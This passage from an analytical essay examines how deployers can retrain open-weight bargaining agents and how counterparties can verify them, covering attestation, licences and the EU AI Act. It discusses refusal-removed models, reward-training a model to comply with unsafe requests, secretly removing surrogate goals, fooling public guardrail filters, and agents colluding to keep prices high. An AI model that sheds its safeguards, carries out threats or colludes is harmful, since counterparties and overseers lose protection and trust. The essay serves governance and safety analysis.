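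The gain also depends on the assumption that nobody sees the override, and it could rise or fall if suppliers recognised a hard agent. A supplier that could take its business elsewhere might do so, which would reduce the gain. A supplier with nowhere else to go would do better to yield, since 30 points is more than nothing, so a reputation for being hard would help the buyer. Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can also retaliate, which the game leaves out.

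Laboratory results support the claim that some deployers would gain. The buyers that Microsoft's researchers trained to seek profit got lower prices, and the greedy agents in Piche and colleagues' experiments took far more than unconditional cooperators did.

Owners have an incentive to remove a surrogate goal secretly. If Bob has trained the goal out of his agent, it can refuse when Alice threatens to burn her money, and he loses nothing. This works only while threateners still believe the agent has the goal. Once enough owners have done the same, threateners have reason to go back to harmful threats, and owners who kept the goal suffer along with those who removed it.

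### Copies that outlast the original

Copies made by other people make a release hard to reverse. 10a Labs found 3,471 original models with their refusals removed and 8,164 compressed copies, mostly made by people other than the original producers. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of these accounts, which had 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but copies on other accounts and sites are unaffected. Copies of a purchasing agent would presumably also remain available if its developer withdrew it after finding a fault in its bargaining.

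People may stop using an open-weight model even though its developer cannot withdraw it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face. Much of the analysis counted only downloads of models less than a year old, because automated software makes many of the downloads of older models and better versions usually appear well within a year. A developer can therefore correct a bad default in the next release and wait for users to switch to it.

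This is less reassuring for bargaining than for tasks that need the newest model. Haggling over a used sofa doesn't require one, and Microsoft's trained buyer had only 4 billion weights. A firm whose old agent gets good prices has little reason to replace it.

### The reply that defaults are sticky

Deployers may leave an agent's bargaining habits unchanged, just as most people never change the settings on a new phone. Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards. If only a few deployers would consider overriding the agent's bargaining habits, the argument's conclusion is true but not very worrying.

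In the game, a sticky default helps only if fewer than 40% of deployers are willing to override it. Overriding gains nothing once 40% have done it, so if that many or more are willing, the result is the same as if everyone were. If 10% are willing and the rest always keep the default, all of the 10% override it, 1% of meetings fail, and the average payoff is 49.5, almost as good as if nobody had. But overriding also gains more when few deployers do it. With 10% hard agents, a hard agent earns 63 per meeting and a soft one 48, and competitors who notice the 15-point difference may become willing to override too.

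Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* gives several reasons why the behaviour of today's models may persist. It mainly covers what companies carry over from one model generation to the next, but two of its reasons also apply to deployers. First, people build software around the behaviour they have seen. If a supplier's system is built for a purchasing agent that refuses once and then settles, orders may stall after a wholesaler retrains the agent. Second, training on a model's output can pass on its traits even after someone has filtered out the obvious signs of them. A firm that trains its own model on a released agent's negotiations could copy the agent's bargaining habits without meaning to.

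Forethought also points out that existing software creates this kind of inertia only for uses that are already common. It describes models' dealings with outsiders as unsettled. A model running a vending machine might give an overly generous deal to anyone who asks nicely, or it might bargain extremely hard, and it is not yet clear whether models will give in to blackmail. So bargaining defaults probably have little inertia today, but those that developers set in the next few years could gain a lot.

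### How many open models people change

The studies cited here count published models and downloads, which give only a rough idea of how many deployers run an open model unchanged.

Many users get their copy of a model from someone other than its developer. Lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models for personal computers, had 16.4% of downloads among models created between August 2024 and August 2025. This was the largest share of any publisher, ahead of the Chinese developer DeepSeek with 9.6%. Repackaging usually means quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Quantisation is not meant to change behaviour, but a careful developer would check whether it shifts bargaining rates.

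Only a small share of the models people publish have had their behaviour deliberately changed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 models with their safeguards removed among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or under 1.7%, but these averaged 15,461 downloads each.

The true share for bargaining could be much higher or lower. It could be higher because a firm that trains a purchasing agent to bargain harder has no reason to publish it. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change bargaining by accident, and a search for removed safeguards would not find those models. It could be lower because many hobbyists want uncensored answers, but few need an agent that bargains hard.

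10a Labs identified 1,643 software projects that use models with their refusals removed. New projects became much more frequent in mid-2025, when a popular program for running models locally made these models easy to install. This happened before the number of such models surged. One family of models, available in that program by default, powers 30% of the projects. Application developers seem to use whichever model is easiest to install. If so, inertia would protect the model developer's bargaining default as long as the original model is the most convenient version, but it would protect an override just as well if someone made a harder-bargaining version easier to install.

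### The case for release

Open weights let outsiders test a disposition without asking the developer. Researchers can retrain the model, examine its internals, and publish results the developer might have preferred to keep quiet. Much of the evidence on how bargaining changes under training exists only because Qwen, Llama and GLM models were available to download. A counterparty can also study the original agent, but it can't learn from this whether a particular deployer has altered their copy.

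With the weights alone, an outsider can measure how often an agent refuses a first demand but cannot read the training documents that led it to do so. Longpre and colleagues report that models whose makers disclosed usable information about their training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

Releasing the weights also limits how much any one developer's default affects prices, because firms have other models to choose from. It also lets a firm keep its negotiations on its own machines, which matters when the prompts contain the highest price it will pay.

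A deployer also has a claim to decide how its own agent bargains, and that claim is strong for adjustable habits such as firmness on price. The deployer is therefore entitled to make many of the changes predicted in the override argument, even though, as in the game, they can leave everyone slightly poorer.

Open weights can even make a default last longer, because no provider can update or retire a deployer's own copy. A wholesaler that likes how its purchasing agent bargains can download the weights and keep using the same agent for as long as it has hardware to run it.

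These considerations favour releasing the weights when the dispositions at stake are mostly adjustable. They are weaker when the model's trained reluctance to carry out threats is the main protection for other people. Even then, withholding the weights achieves little if an equally capable open model would carry out threats after the same retraining.

### What licences forbid

A developer can attach conditions to the weights, but many licences allow users to change behaviour the developer set. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of removing refusals from open models, lists the licence terms that applied to its modified models. Apache 2.0, a common permissive licence, allows people to redistribute modified models, the Mistral Research Licence allows this only for research, and the use policy for Google's Gemma models forbids "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters".

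Because of that clause, the researchers did not release their altered versions of one Gemma model. Other people had already posted similar versions on Hugging Face. The licence restrained those who read it carefully and had a reputation to protect, which may well include a large company with a purchasing department.

The Gemma wording would probably not cover a surrogate goal or a habit of refusing first offers, so a developer would need a separate clause to protect either. That clause may be lost as others modify and republish the model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which traces the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, finds that licences tend to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones (copyleft terms require derivatives to stay open), and that model descriptions get shorter. A wholesaler that downloads a copy of a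 copy may see neither the ban on retraining nor any mention of the default. The developer would also struggle to detect a breach. Casper and colleagues describe tests that compare two sets of weights to determine whether one model descends from the other, but a firm that runs its agent privately does not share its weights.

### What the EU AI Act asks of modifiers

The EU AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, broadly the company that develops it and places it on the market under its own name. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model can also become a provider, but only if it changes the model enough. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the test as whether the modification uses more than one-third of the computing that went into training the original. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, describes this figure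 as an indication. The underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm.

Retraining a bargaining disposition would fall far below the threshold. For a given model, the computing needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens processed. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the threshold corresponds to about 5 trillion. Three passes through the wholesaler's 4,000 conversations, at 2,000 tokens each, would process 24 million tokens, about 1/200,000 of the threshold.

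A deployer often does not know how much computing went into training the original model. If it cannot estimate the amount, according to the law firm Freshfields, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Training by reward uses more computing per example but still falls far short of the lower threshold. The prisoner's dilemma runs by Piche and colleagues took about six hours on one H100 chip. The chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the runs used at most roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1,500 times fewer than the lower threshold.

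The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A smaller change could still count as significant, since the Commission judges each case separately and its guidelines do not bind the courts. But making an agent refuse more often hardly gives it a new capability. A firm that did reach the threshold would mainly have to document what it changed and which data it used, and would not have to preserve the original behaviour.

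Below the threshold, it is unclear who is responsible for the modified model. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that responsibility stays with the original provider, unless the firm that modified the model markets it under its own name. Yet the Act does not require that firm to tell the provider anything. Orrick therefore advises providers to write contracts that require customers to report modifications and allow audits, and that limit how customers can fine-tune the model.

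An open release leaves little room for such contracts. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, including technical documentation for the authorities, but only if the licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model freely. The guidelines allow safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on using the agent for extortion might qualify, but a ban on retraining it to make lower opening offers almost certainly would not, and the developer could lose the exemption by including one. Models with systemic risk don't get the exemption, so their developers can add restrictions more freely.

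Other parts of the Act apply to an agent whether or not anyone has retrained it. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists bans on systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. A supplier's sales clerk should therefore learn that the buyer is an AI, but will not learn whether it still bargains the way its developer advertised.

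### Retraining one's own model first

Since neither licences nor the law will keep a default in place, a developer should find out before release how retraining can change the model. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in 2025, focusing on biological and cybersecurity risks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had expert staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

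They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and in cybersecurity, using hacking competitions.

On one set of questions about biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline. A developer that tested only the first version would have learned nothing about how well the model could answer those questions. In cybersecurity, retraining made little difference, partly because the original version had not refused those tasks.

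Wallace and colleagues found that the retrained model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on almost every test and was often only slightly ahead of other open models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the retrained model stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold in both fields. The results contributed to the decision to release the weights. The researchers list several weaknesses, such as small training sets and simple tools, that could have made them underestimate the worst case. They also did not retrain the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look riskier relative to them than it was.

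### A worst-case test for bargaining

OpenAI wanted to know whether retraining could produce a dangerous ability. A developer can assume that retraining will remove a model's default bargaining behaviour, so the useful measurements are how much the retraining costs, what the deployer earns from it and what everyone else loses.

The developer could retrain its agent at several budgets, both on examples and by reward, and have the resulting agents negotiate. Games between two default agents, between a default agent and an altered one, and between two altered agents would provide measured payoffs to replace the invented ones in the illustrative game. The last pairing is easy to neglect, but it affects how many deployers choose hard bargaining. If two hard agents sometimes reach a deal and average 10 points each instead of zero, hard bargaining becomes less risky and more deployers choose it.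 The hard share rises from 40% to 50%, and the average payoff falls from 42 to 40.

The developer can use the same games to estimate who is likely to override the bargaining behaviour. If the altered agent earns 20 more points per negotiation, each point is worth $1, and the alteration costs $5,000, including staff time, the override pays for itself after 250 negotiations, as long as most opponents stay soft. For destructive threats, the developer should also record how often the altered agent carries them out and how much the victims lose, because the deployer's profit doesn't account for this harm.

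Releasing the weights can also harm deployers that keep the default behaviour, because anyone can train an agent to exploit the published one, as Piche and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b. The developer should train opponents against its unmodified agent and measure how much they gain at its expense. The developer's hosted agents may also be exposed if they share the same habits, since Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can use open models to find flaws in similar closed ones.

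Finally, the developer should retrain rival open models in the same way. If one of them then bargains as hard for the same money, the new release adds little. OpenAI applied this reasoning to biology. Both Wallace and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues caution that small additions can accumulate. In the game, suppose that ten releases each lower the cost of an override by 2 points, from 20 to 0, and each adds 4 percentage points of hard agents. The first release raises the share of failed meetings from zero to only 0.16%, but by the tenth the share is 16%.

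Laboratory tests can't show how many deployers would change the agent's bargaining behaviour, but a developer can estimate this by releasing the model in stages, offering hosted fine-tuning before it publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that a provider using the service for this purpose would normally leave the training data unrestricted, to see what customers do when nothing stops them. A few months of use would show what share of customers train the agent to bargain harder, and how many change its bargaining by accident. The estimate would probably be too low, since a firm that wants its agent to carry out threats can wait until the weights are released.

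## Judging another party's agent

A supplier receives an enquiry from the wholesaler's purchasing agent. The wholesaler adds that the agent runs model X, which bargains fairly. The developer may have published good test results for model X, but they apply to this negotiation only if the supplier can find out:

- which weights produce the replies, including any adapter
- whether anyone has retrained them since the tests
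- what instructions and surrounding software the agent works under
- whether the wholesaler can overrule the agent, replace it or act without it

An agent that never carries out threats does not protect the other party if its owner can read that party's refusal and buy the hostile advertisements themselves.

Economists have studied a similar problem called strategic delegation, in which an owner sends an agent to bargain because the agent will act differently than the owner would.

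### Commitments the other side can see

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. The seller has no reason to believe him when he calls $16,000 his limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, he would now gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale. If the seller doesn't know about the bet, the buyer has given up his flexibility and gained nothing.

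A bargaining agent can serve the same purpose if its instructions are hard to change and the other side can see this. But Schelling notes that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, so he imagines institutions whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. A provider that hosts thousands of agents could be such an institution, because if it made an exception for one customer, everyone who deals with its other customers' agents might stop trusting it, but a wholesaler that holds the weights itself can change them without asking anyone.

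In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied competing owners who choose how to pay their managers. When the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner rewards extra output more than the firm's profit justifies. When the firms compete on price, managers receive less than the extra profit they bring in.

Rewarding a manager for volume can raise a firm's profit if its rival knows about the reward, but lower it otherwise. In a hypothetical market, two firms have costs of $10 a unit, and the price in dollars is 100 minus their total output. If both maximise profit, each makes 30 units and earns $900. Now one owner rewards its manager for volume, and the manager makes 45 units. If the rival knows this, it does best to cut its output to 22.5 units, and the first firm earns $1,012.50. If the rival doesn't know, it keeps making 30, which pushes the price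 down to $25, and the first firm earns only $675. If both owners visibly reward volume, each firm makes 36 units and earns $648, less than the $900 each would earn if neither could commit to such a reward.

### Commitments the other side cannot see

A deployer's private retraining resembles a secret contract with an agent. In the basic case of *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991), such a contract cannot commit anyone. That case assumes everyone knows that owner and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract solves the usual problems of managing an agent. A hidden contract then does not change the game's Nash equilibrium outcomes, in which neither side could gain by changing only its own plan. The result can fail when these assumptions do not hold.

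Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, give a small example that fits the purchasing agent. A supplier makes one offer. A low offer gives the supplier $5 and the buyer $1, a high offer gives the supplier $1 and the buyer $5, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. A buyer bargaining in person would accept the low offer, since $1 is better than nothing. The buyer can instead send an agent under a tough contract, which pays the agent to refuse low offers. A supplier who sees the contract makes the high offer. One who cannot see it, but believes the agent is tough with probability p, compares

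low offer: 5(1 − p)

high offer: 1

The high offer is better only if p is above 4/5.

Koçkesen and Ok argue that the supplier can often infer from the hiring alone that the agent has a tough contract, because a buyer would hardly pay for an agent who accepts the same low offer. Their argument requires that hiring is visible and costly, and that nobody renegotiates the contract after the game starts. It applies poorly to AI agents because a wholesaler has an obvious reason to deploy one whatever its disposition, which is to save staff time. The supplier therefore learns little from the agent's use about how it will bargain.

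A widely used default can also create the necessary belief. Suppose a developer makes its agent tough by default and 90% of deployers keep that setting. A supplier that knows this makes the high offer without checking each agent. If only 70% keep the setting, a low offer earns the supplier $1.50 on average, so it makes low offers to everyone, and the deployers that kept the default lose their deals. Each deployer also has a private reason to soften its agent, because some suppliers will make low offers anyway, and a secretly weak agent collects the $1 that a tough one turns down.

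*Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) studies contracts that owners announce publicly but can always renegotiate in secret. It finds that whether an announcement commits the owner depends on how the agents' best actions respond to each other and on how the opponent's actions affect the owner. A developer's public description of its model resembles such an announcement. It can therefore influence a counterparty even when the developer could retrain the model in secret, but whether it does depends on the negotiation.

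In general, an agent's unseen disposition can work as a commitment if the other side has independent reasons to think the agent probably has it, and if owners gain little by changing it or find the change expensive. It stops working once owners can gain by changing it privately and the other side knows this.

### Believing in a surrogate goal

Surrogate goals are vulnerable in exactly this way, because Bob profits by secretly removing the goal while Alice still believes in it. How much trust she needs depends on the costs. Suppose her demand is worth $300 to her, the advertisements cost $100, and Bob's agent gives in to half of such threats. If she always carries out a threat after a refusal, threatening to advertise earns her 0.5 × 300 − 0.5 × 100 = $100 on average. Threatening to burn k dollars works only if the agent has the surrogate goal, which she believes with probability p. Her average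 gain is then

0.5p × 300 − (1 − 0.5p) × k

With k = 100, this reaches $100 only if p = 1, so Alice goes back to the advertisements if she has any doubt that the goal exists. Bob can compensate her by having his agent respond to a cheaper burning threat as it would to the $100 campaign. If burning $80 is enough, Alice has to be about 95% sure that the goal exists, and if $50 is enough, about 86%. Such a discount can offset small doubts, but not a general suspicion that owners remove the goal.

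Bob could also make his agent less likely to give in to ordinary threats, so that Alice prefers to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that if Alice ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, Bob's agent may respond to a real threat in a way he does not want.

Proof that an agent has a surrogate goal may not satisfy counterparties, because an owner who expects conflict to be harmless has a reason to demand more. In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk expects counterparties to take part only if doing so does not encourage higher demands. It plans to study whether an owner can show this by giving an AI a surrogate goal and then delegating to it fully, since counterparties could verify the change of goal. That would require evidence that the owner will not step in later.

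### Verified demands can collide

Verification also helps owners who want to commit to hard demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Because each AI can verify the other's demand only some time after it is locked in, both can lock in 60% before either learns what the other has done, and the demands add up to 120%.

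Schelling described the same danger in bargaining by letter. If a signed offer binds its sender immediately but takes days to arrive, both sides can commit themselves to incompatible offers before either receives the other's.

Faster verification reduces the risk that two AIs lock in incompatible demands. Suppose each AI locks in a demand for 60% at a random moment within ten days, unless it has already verified the other's demand, in which case it accepts 40%. If verification takes a day, both lock in 60% with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If it takes an hour, the probability is 0.8%. But the first to lock in still gets 60% if the other verifies the demand in time, so both still have reason to act early. If both choose random moments within two days instead of ten, and verification takes a day, the probability that both lock in 60% rises to 75%.

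An AI could promise to drop its demand if it finds that the other side has made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would solve the problem, because the other side could exploit the promise by demanding more. Each AI may then prefer to keep its unconditional demand.

Without verification, the other side could dismiss a 60% demand as a bluff. A system that proves what an agent will do is therefore as useful to the owner of an unreasonable agent as to the owner of a fair one. It can harm the owner of a soft agent, because a supplier that is certain the agent will concede has no reason to offer more.

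### A provider's statement

If the wholesaler uses a hosted model, the provider knows which version it runs and whether the wholesaler has trained it through the service. The provider could confirm both to the supplier, along with the instructions it receives with each request. This is cheap and needs no special hardware.

The supplier then has to trust a company that the wholesaler pays. It also has to know that the statement applies to the messages it receives, because the wholesaler could show a genuine statement about model X and send replies from another model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) includes deployers who lie about which model they are running among the adversaries that oversight of deployed models must withstand. The provider could prevent this substitution by signing each reply, so the supplier can check where it came from.

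Ansari rates twenty ways of governing deployed models and finds that commercial technology already supports fifteen of them. Those fifteen are ready only where the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability, but a supplier most needs protection from a deployer that does not cooperate.

### Attesting the running weights

Hardware can reduce how much the supplier has to take on trust. A trusted execution environment is part of a computer that the processor isolates from all other software, including the operating system. When a program starts there, the hardware computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.

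In remote attestation, the supplier sends a random number, and the hardware returns a signed report containing that number and the hash. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks. The signature must trace back to the processor's manufacturer, the hash must match software the supplier trusts, and the random number must be fresh so nobody can reuse an old report.

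These checks show what the computer started with. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out that attestation alone does not guarantee what the device computes afterwards. Proof of execution addresses this by producing evidence only if a particular program has run to completion without tampering.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) connects a model's test results to its later conversations. Secure hardware runs a test and signs a statement linking the model's hash to its score. When the provider later loads a model for use, the hardware compares that model's hash with the signed one and stops if they differ. If they match, it can sign a statement that links the model, the score, the prompt and the reply.

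If the test were a set of negotiations, the supplier could use a hash to check that the agent writing to it was the one that had earned the score. The wholesaler's training on friendly sales conversations would change the hash, but the mismatch would not show what had changed. The supplier would not detect an adapter stored in a separate file unless the hash covered that file too. The test also has to use the agent's real instructions.

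With open weights, the supplier can download the published model, check its hash against the attested one and play as many test games as it likes. Without attestation, those games show only how the published copy behaves. Attestation also creates a risk for the wholesaler, because a supplier that knows exactly which model it faces can train its own agent to exploit it, as Piche and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b.

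Researchers disagree about whether secure hardware can handle large models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (March 2026) calls it impractical to fine-tune or run a large model entirely inside such hardware, because memory is limited and performance is slower. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (September 2026), Duddu and He consider it practical now that secure hardware supports graphics processors and the major cloud companies offer it. Their work is newer and includes a working prototype, so the memory objection looks weaker than it did.

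Purely cryptographic methods that hide the data from the computer processing it are much slower. Duddu and He put the overhead at hundreds of seconds per token. Even at 100 seconds per token, a 50-token reply would take over 80 minutes.

Secure hardware requires everyone to trust its manufacturer. Duddu and He also leave out side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from indirect signs such as timing or power use. These attacks matter more when the wholesaler owns the machine. If the wholesaler extracted the signing key, it could forge reports.

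### Proving that a safeguard ran

The wholesaler may refuse to reveal its agent's instructions, which could include the highest price it will pay. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove that a safeguard ran while keeping the agent private. A public program inside secure hardware handles every message to and from the agent and applies the safeguard. The hardware then signs the program's hash together with a hash of the message and the reply.

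The researchers altered the safeguard's code in 10 trials, the signed report in 100 and the reply in another 100. The checks caught every alteration. Secure hardware made the safeguards and replies 25% to 38% slower. Renting the secure server cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one, though only $0.19 an hour.

Jin and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of safety. One of their filters caught only 54% of unsafe content, and an owner can study the public code to find ways around it. Their agent also used GPT-5.1 through an outside service, so the person checking the proof had to decide whether to trust that service.

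The design would suit the scaffolding for surrogate goals, although Jin and colleagues tested only filters for unsafe content and false claims. The public program could rewrite Alice's message before Bob's private agent read it. The agent then could not treat harmless and harmful threats differently, whatever its weights or instructions, and Alice would not need to know which model Bob used. She would still depend on the rewriting being accurate and on Bob having no other way to tell the agent what she had written.

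### Testing the agent from outside

The supplier can also run test negotiations with the agent, which measure the combined effect of its weights, instructions and software. Suppose the supplier thinks the agent is equally likely to be the original Qwen3-8B, which refused 86% of first requests, or the version softened by persuasion training, which refused 29%. One refusal raises the probability of the original to 75%. Five refusals in separate negotiations raise it to 99.6%.

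However, the supplier will seldom face only two possibilities, and an agent retrained to be tougher would easily pass this test. The wholesaler might also recognise a test and answer it with a different model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* makes the general point that such tests cover only known patterns and cannot confirm that the model in use is the expected one.

The methods answer different parts of the supplier's enquiry:

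| What the supplier wants to know | Provider's signed statement | Hardware attestation | Test negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which weights are running | Yes, if it trusts the provider | Yes, if the hash covers any adapter | No |
| Whether anyone retrained them | Yes, for training on the provider's service | Yes, by comparison with a known hash | Only if behaviour changed noticeably |
| What instructions they have | Those the provider receives | Those the signed report covers | Only through their effects |
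| How the agent bargains | Only if the provider tested it | Only together with a test | Yes, in the situations tested |
| Whether the owner can step in | No | Only within the attested program | No |

No method fully answers the last question. The wholesaler could partly answer it by giving the attested program sole control of the money for a deal, but could still spend other money on a hostile campaign.

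### Contracts, mediators and repeated dealing

The supplier can also look for arrangements that make fair dealing profitable for any agent, so that the agent's disposition matters less. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of arrangement in *CoopEval*. They told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash, to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. The models faced each other in every combination and made over 50,000 decisions.

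In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the defector gets 3. Each arrangement changes these incentives:

- **Contract:** The agents agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 2 points, the cooperator ends up with 2 and the defector with 1. Cooperating then earns more whatever the other side does.
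- **Mediator:** Each agent may let a third party choose for it, following a published plan. The mediator might cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating then never earns less than defecting.
- **Repetition:** The same agents meet again with probability 0.8 after each round. If each cooperates until the other defects and then always defects, cooperation earns 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points on average, while defecting from the start earns 3 + 4 = 7.
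- **Reputation:** Agents change partners each round but see a partner's recent history. In one version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

For contracts and mediators, the models proposed the terms themselves and voted on them. Tewolde and colleagues scaled the results so that 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. They also simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common:

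| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection for higher earnings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, with the partner's history only | 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The last column matters most for a supplier worried about retraining. Selection for profit strengthens cooperation when there is a contract, a mediator or repeated dealing, because cooperating is then profitable. Without such an arrangement, selection removes the little cooperation there was, much as ordinary reinforcement learning did in the experiments by Piche and colleagues.

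Selecting among existing models differs from retraining one, though, and Tewolde and colleagues leave fine-tuned agents to future work. They prove that all four kinds of arrangement can sustain cooperation in theory, but universal defection remains possible under each. The average also depends on the models. GPT-4o scored only 24% with a mediator, partly because it often failed to delegate.

The weak results for reputation are a reason for caution about relying on an agent's track record. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. A wholesaler's record of years of fair dealing might therefore do little to win cooperation from another firm's AI agent. Repeated dealing with the same supplier looks more promising.

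In these games, software enforced the payments and carried out the mediator's plan. A real contract needs someone who can detect a breach and collect the payment. Cooperation can also hurt outsiders, and Tewolde and colleagues mention collusion as a risk. Two suppliers' agents could use the same kind of contract to keep prices high for the wholesaler.

A contract to deter destructive threats only needs to cover acts that a third party can observe. Suppose a trading platform requires Alice to leave a deposit, which she forfeits if she runs a hostile campaign after a refusal. In the earlier example, the threat to advertise earned her $100 on average, and she had to carry it out half the time. A deposit of more than $200 would therefore make the threat unprofitable, regardless of which model her agent ran or how she had trained it. Bob would not have to inspect her agent, but the platform would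 have to be able to trace the campaign to her.
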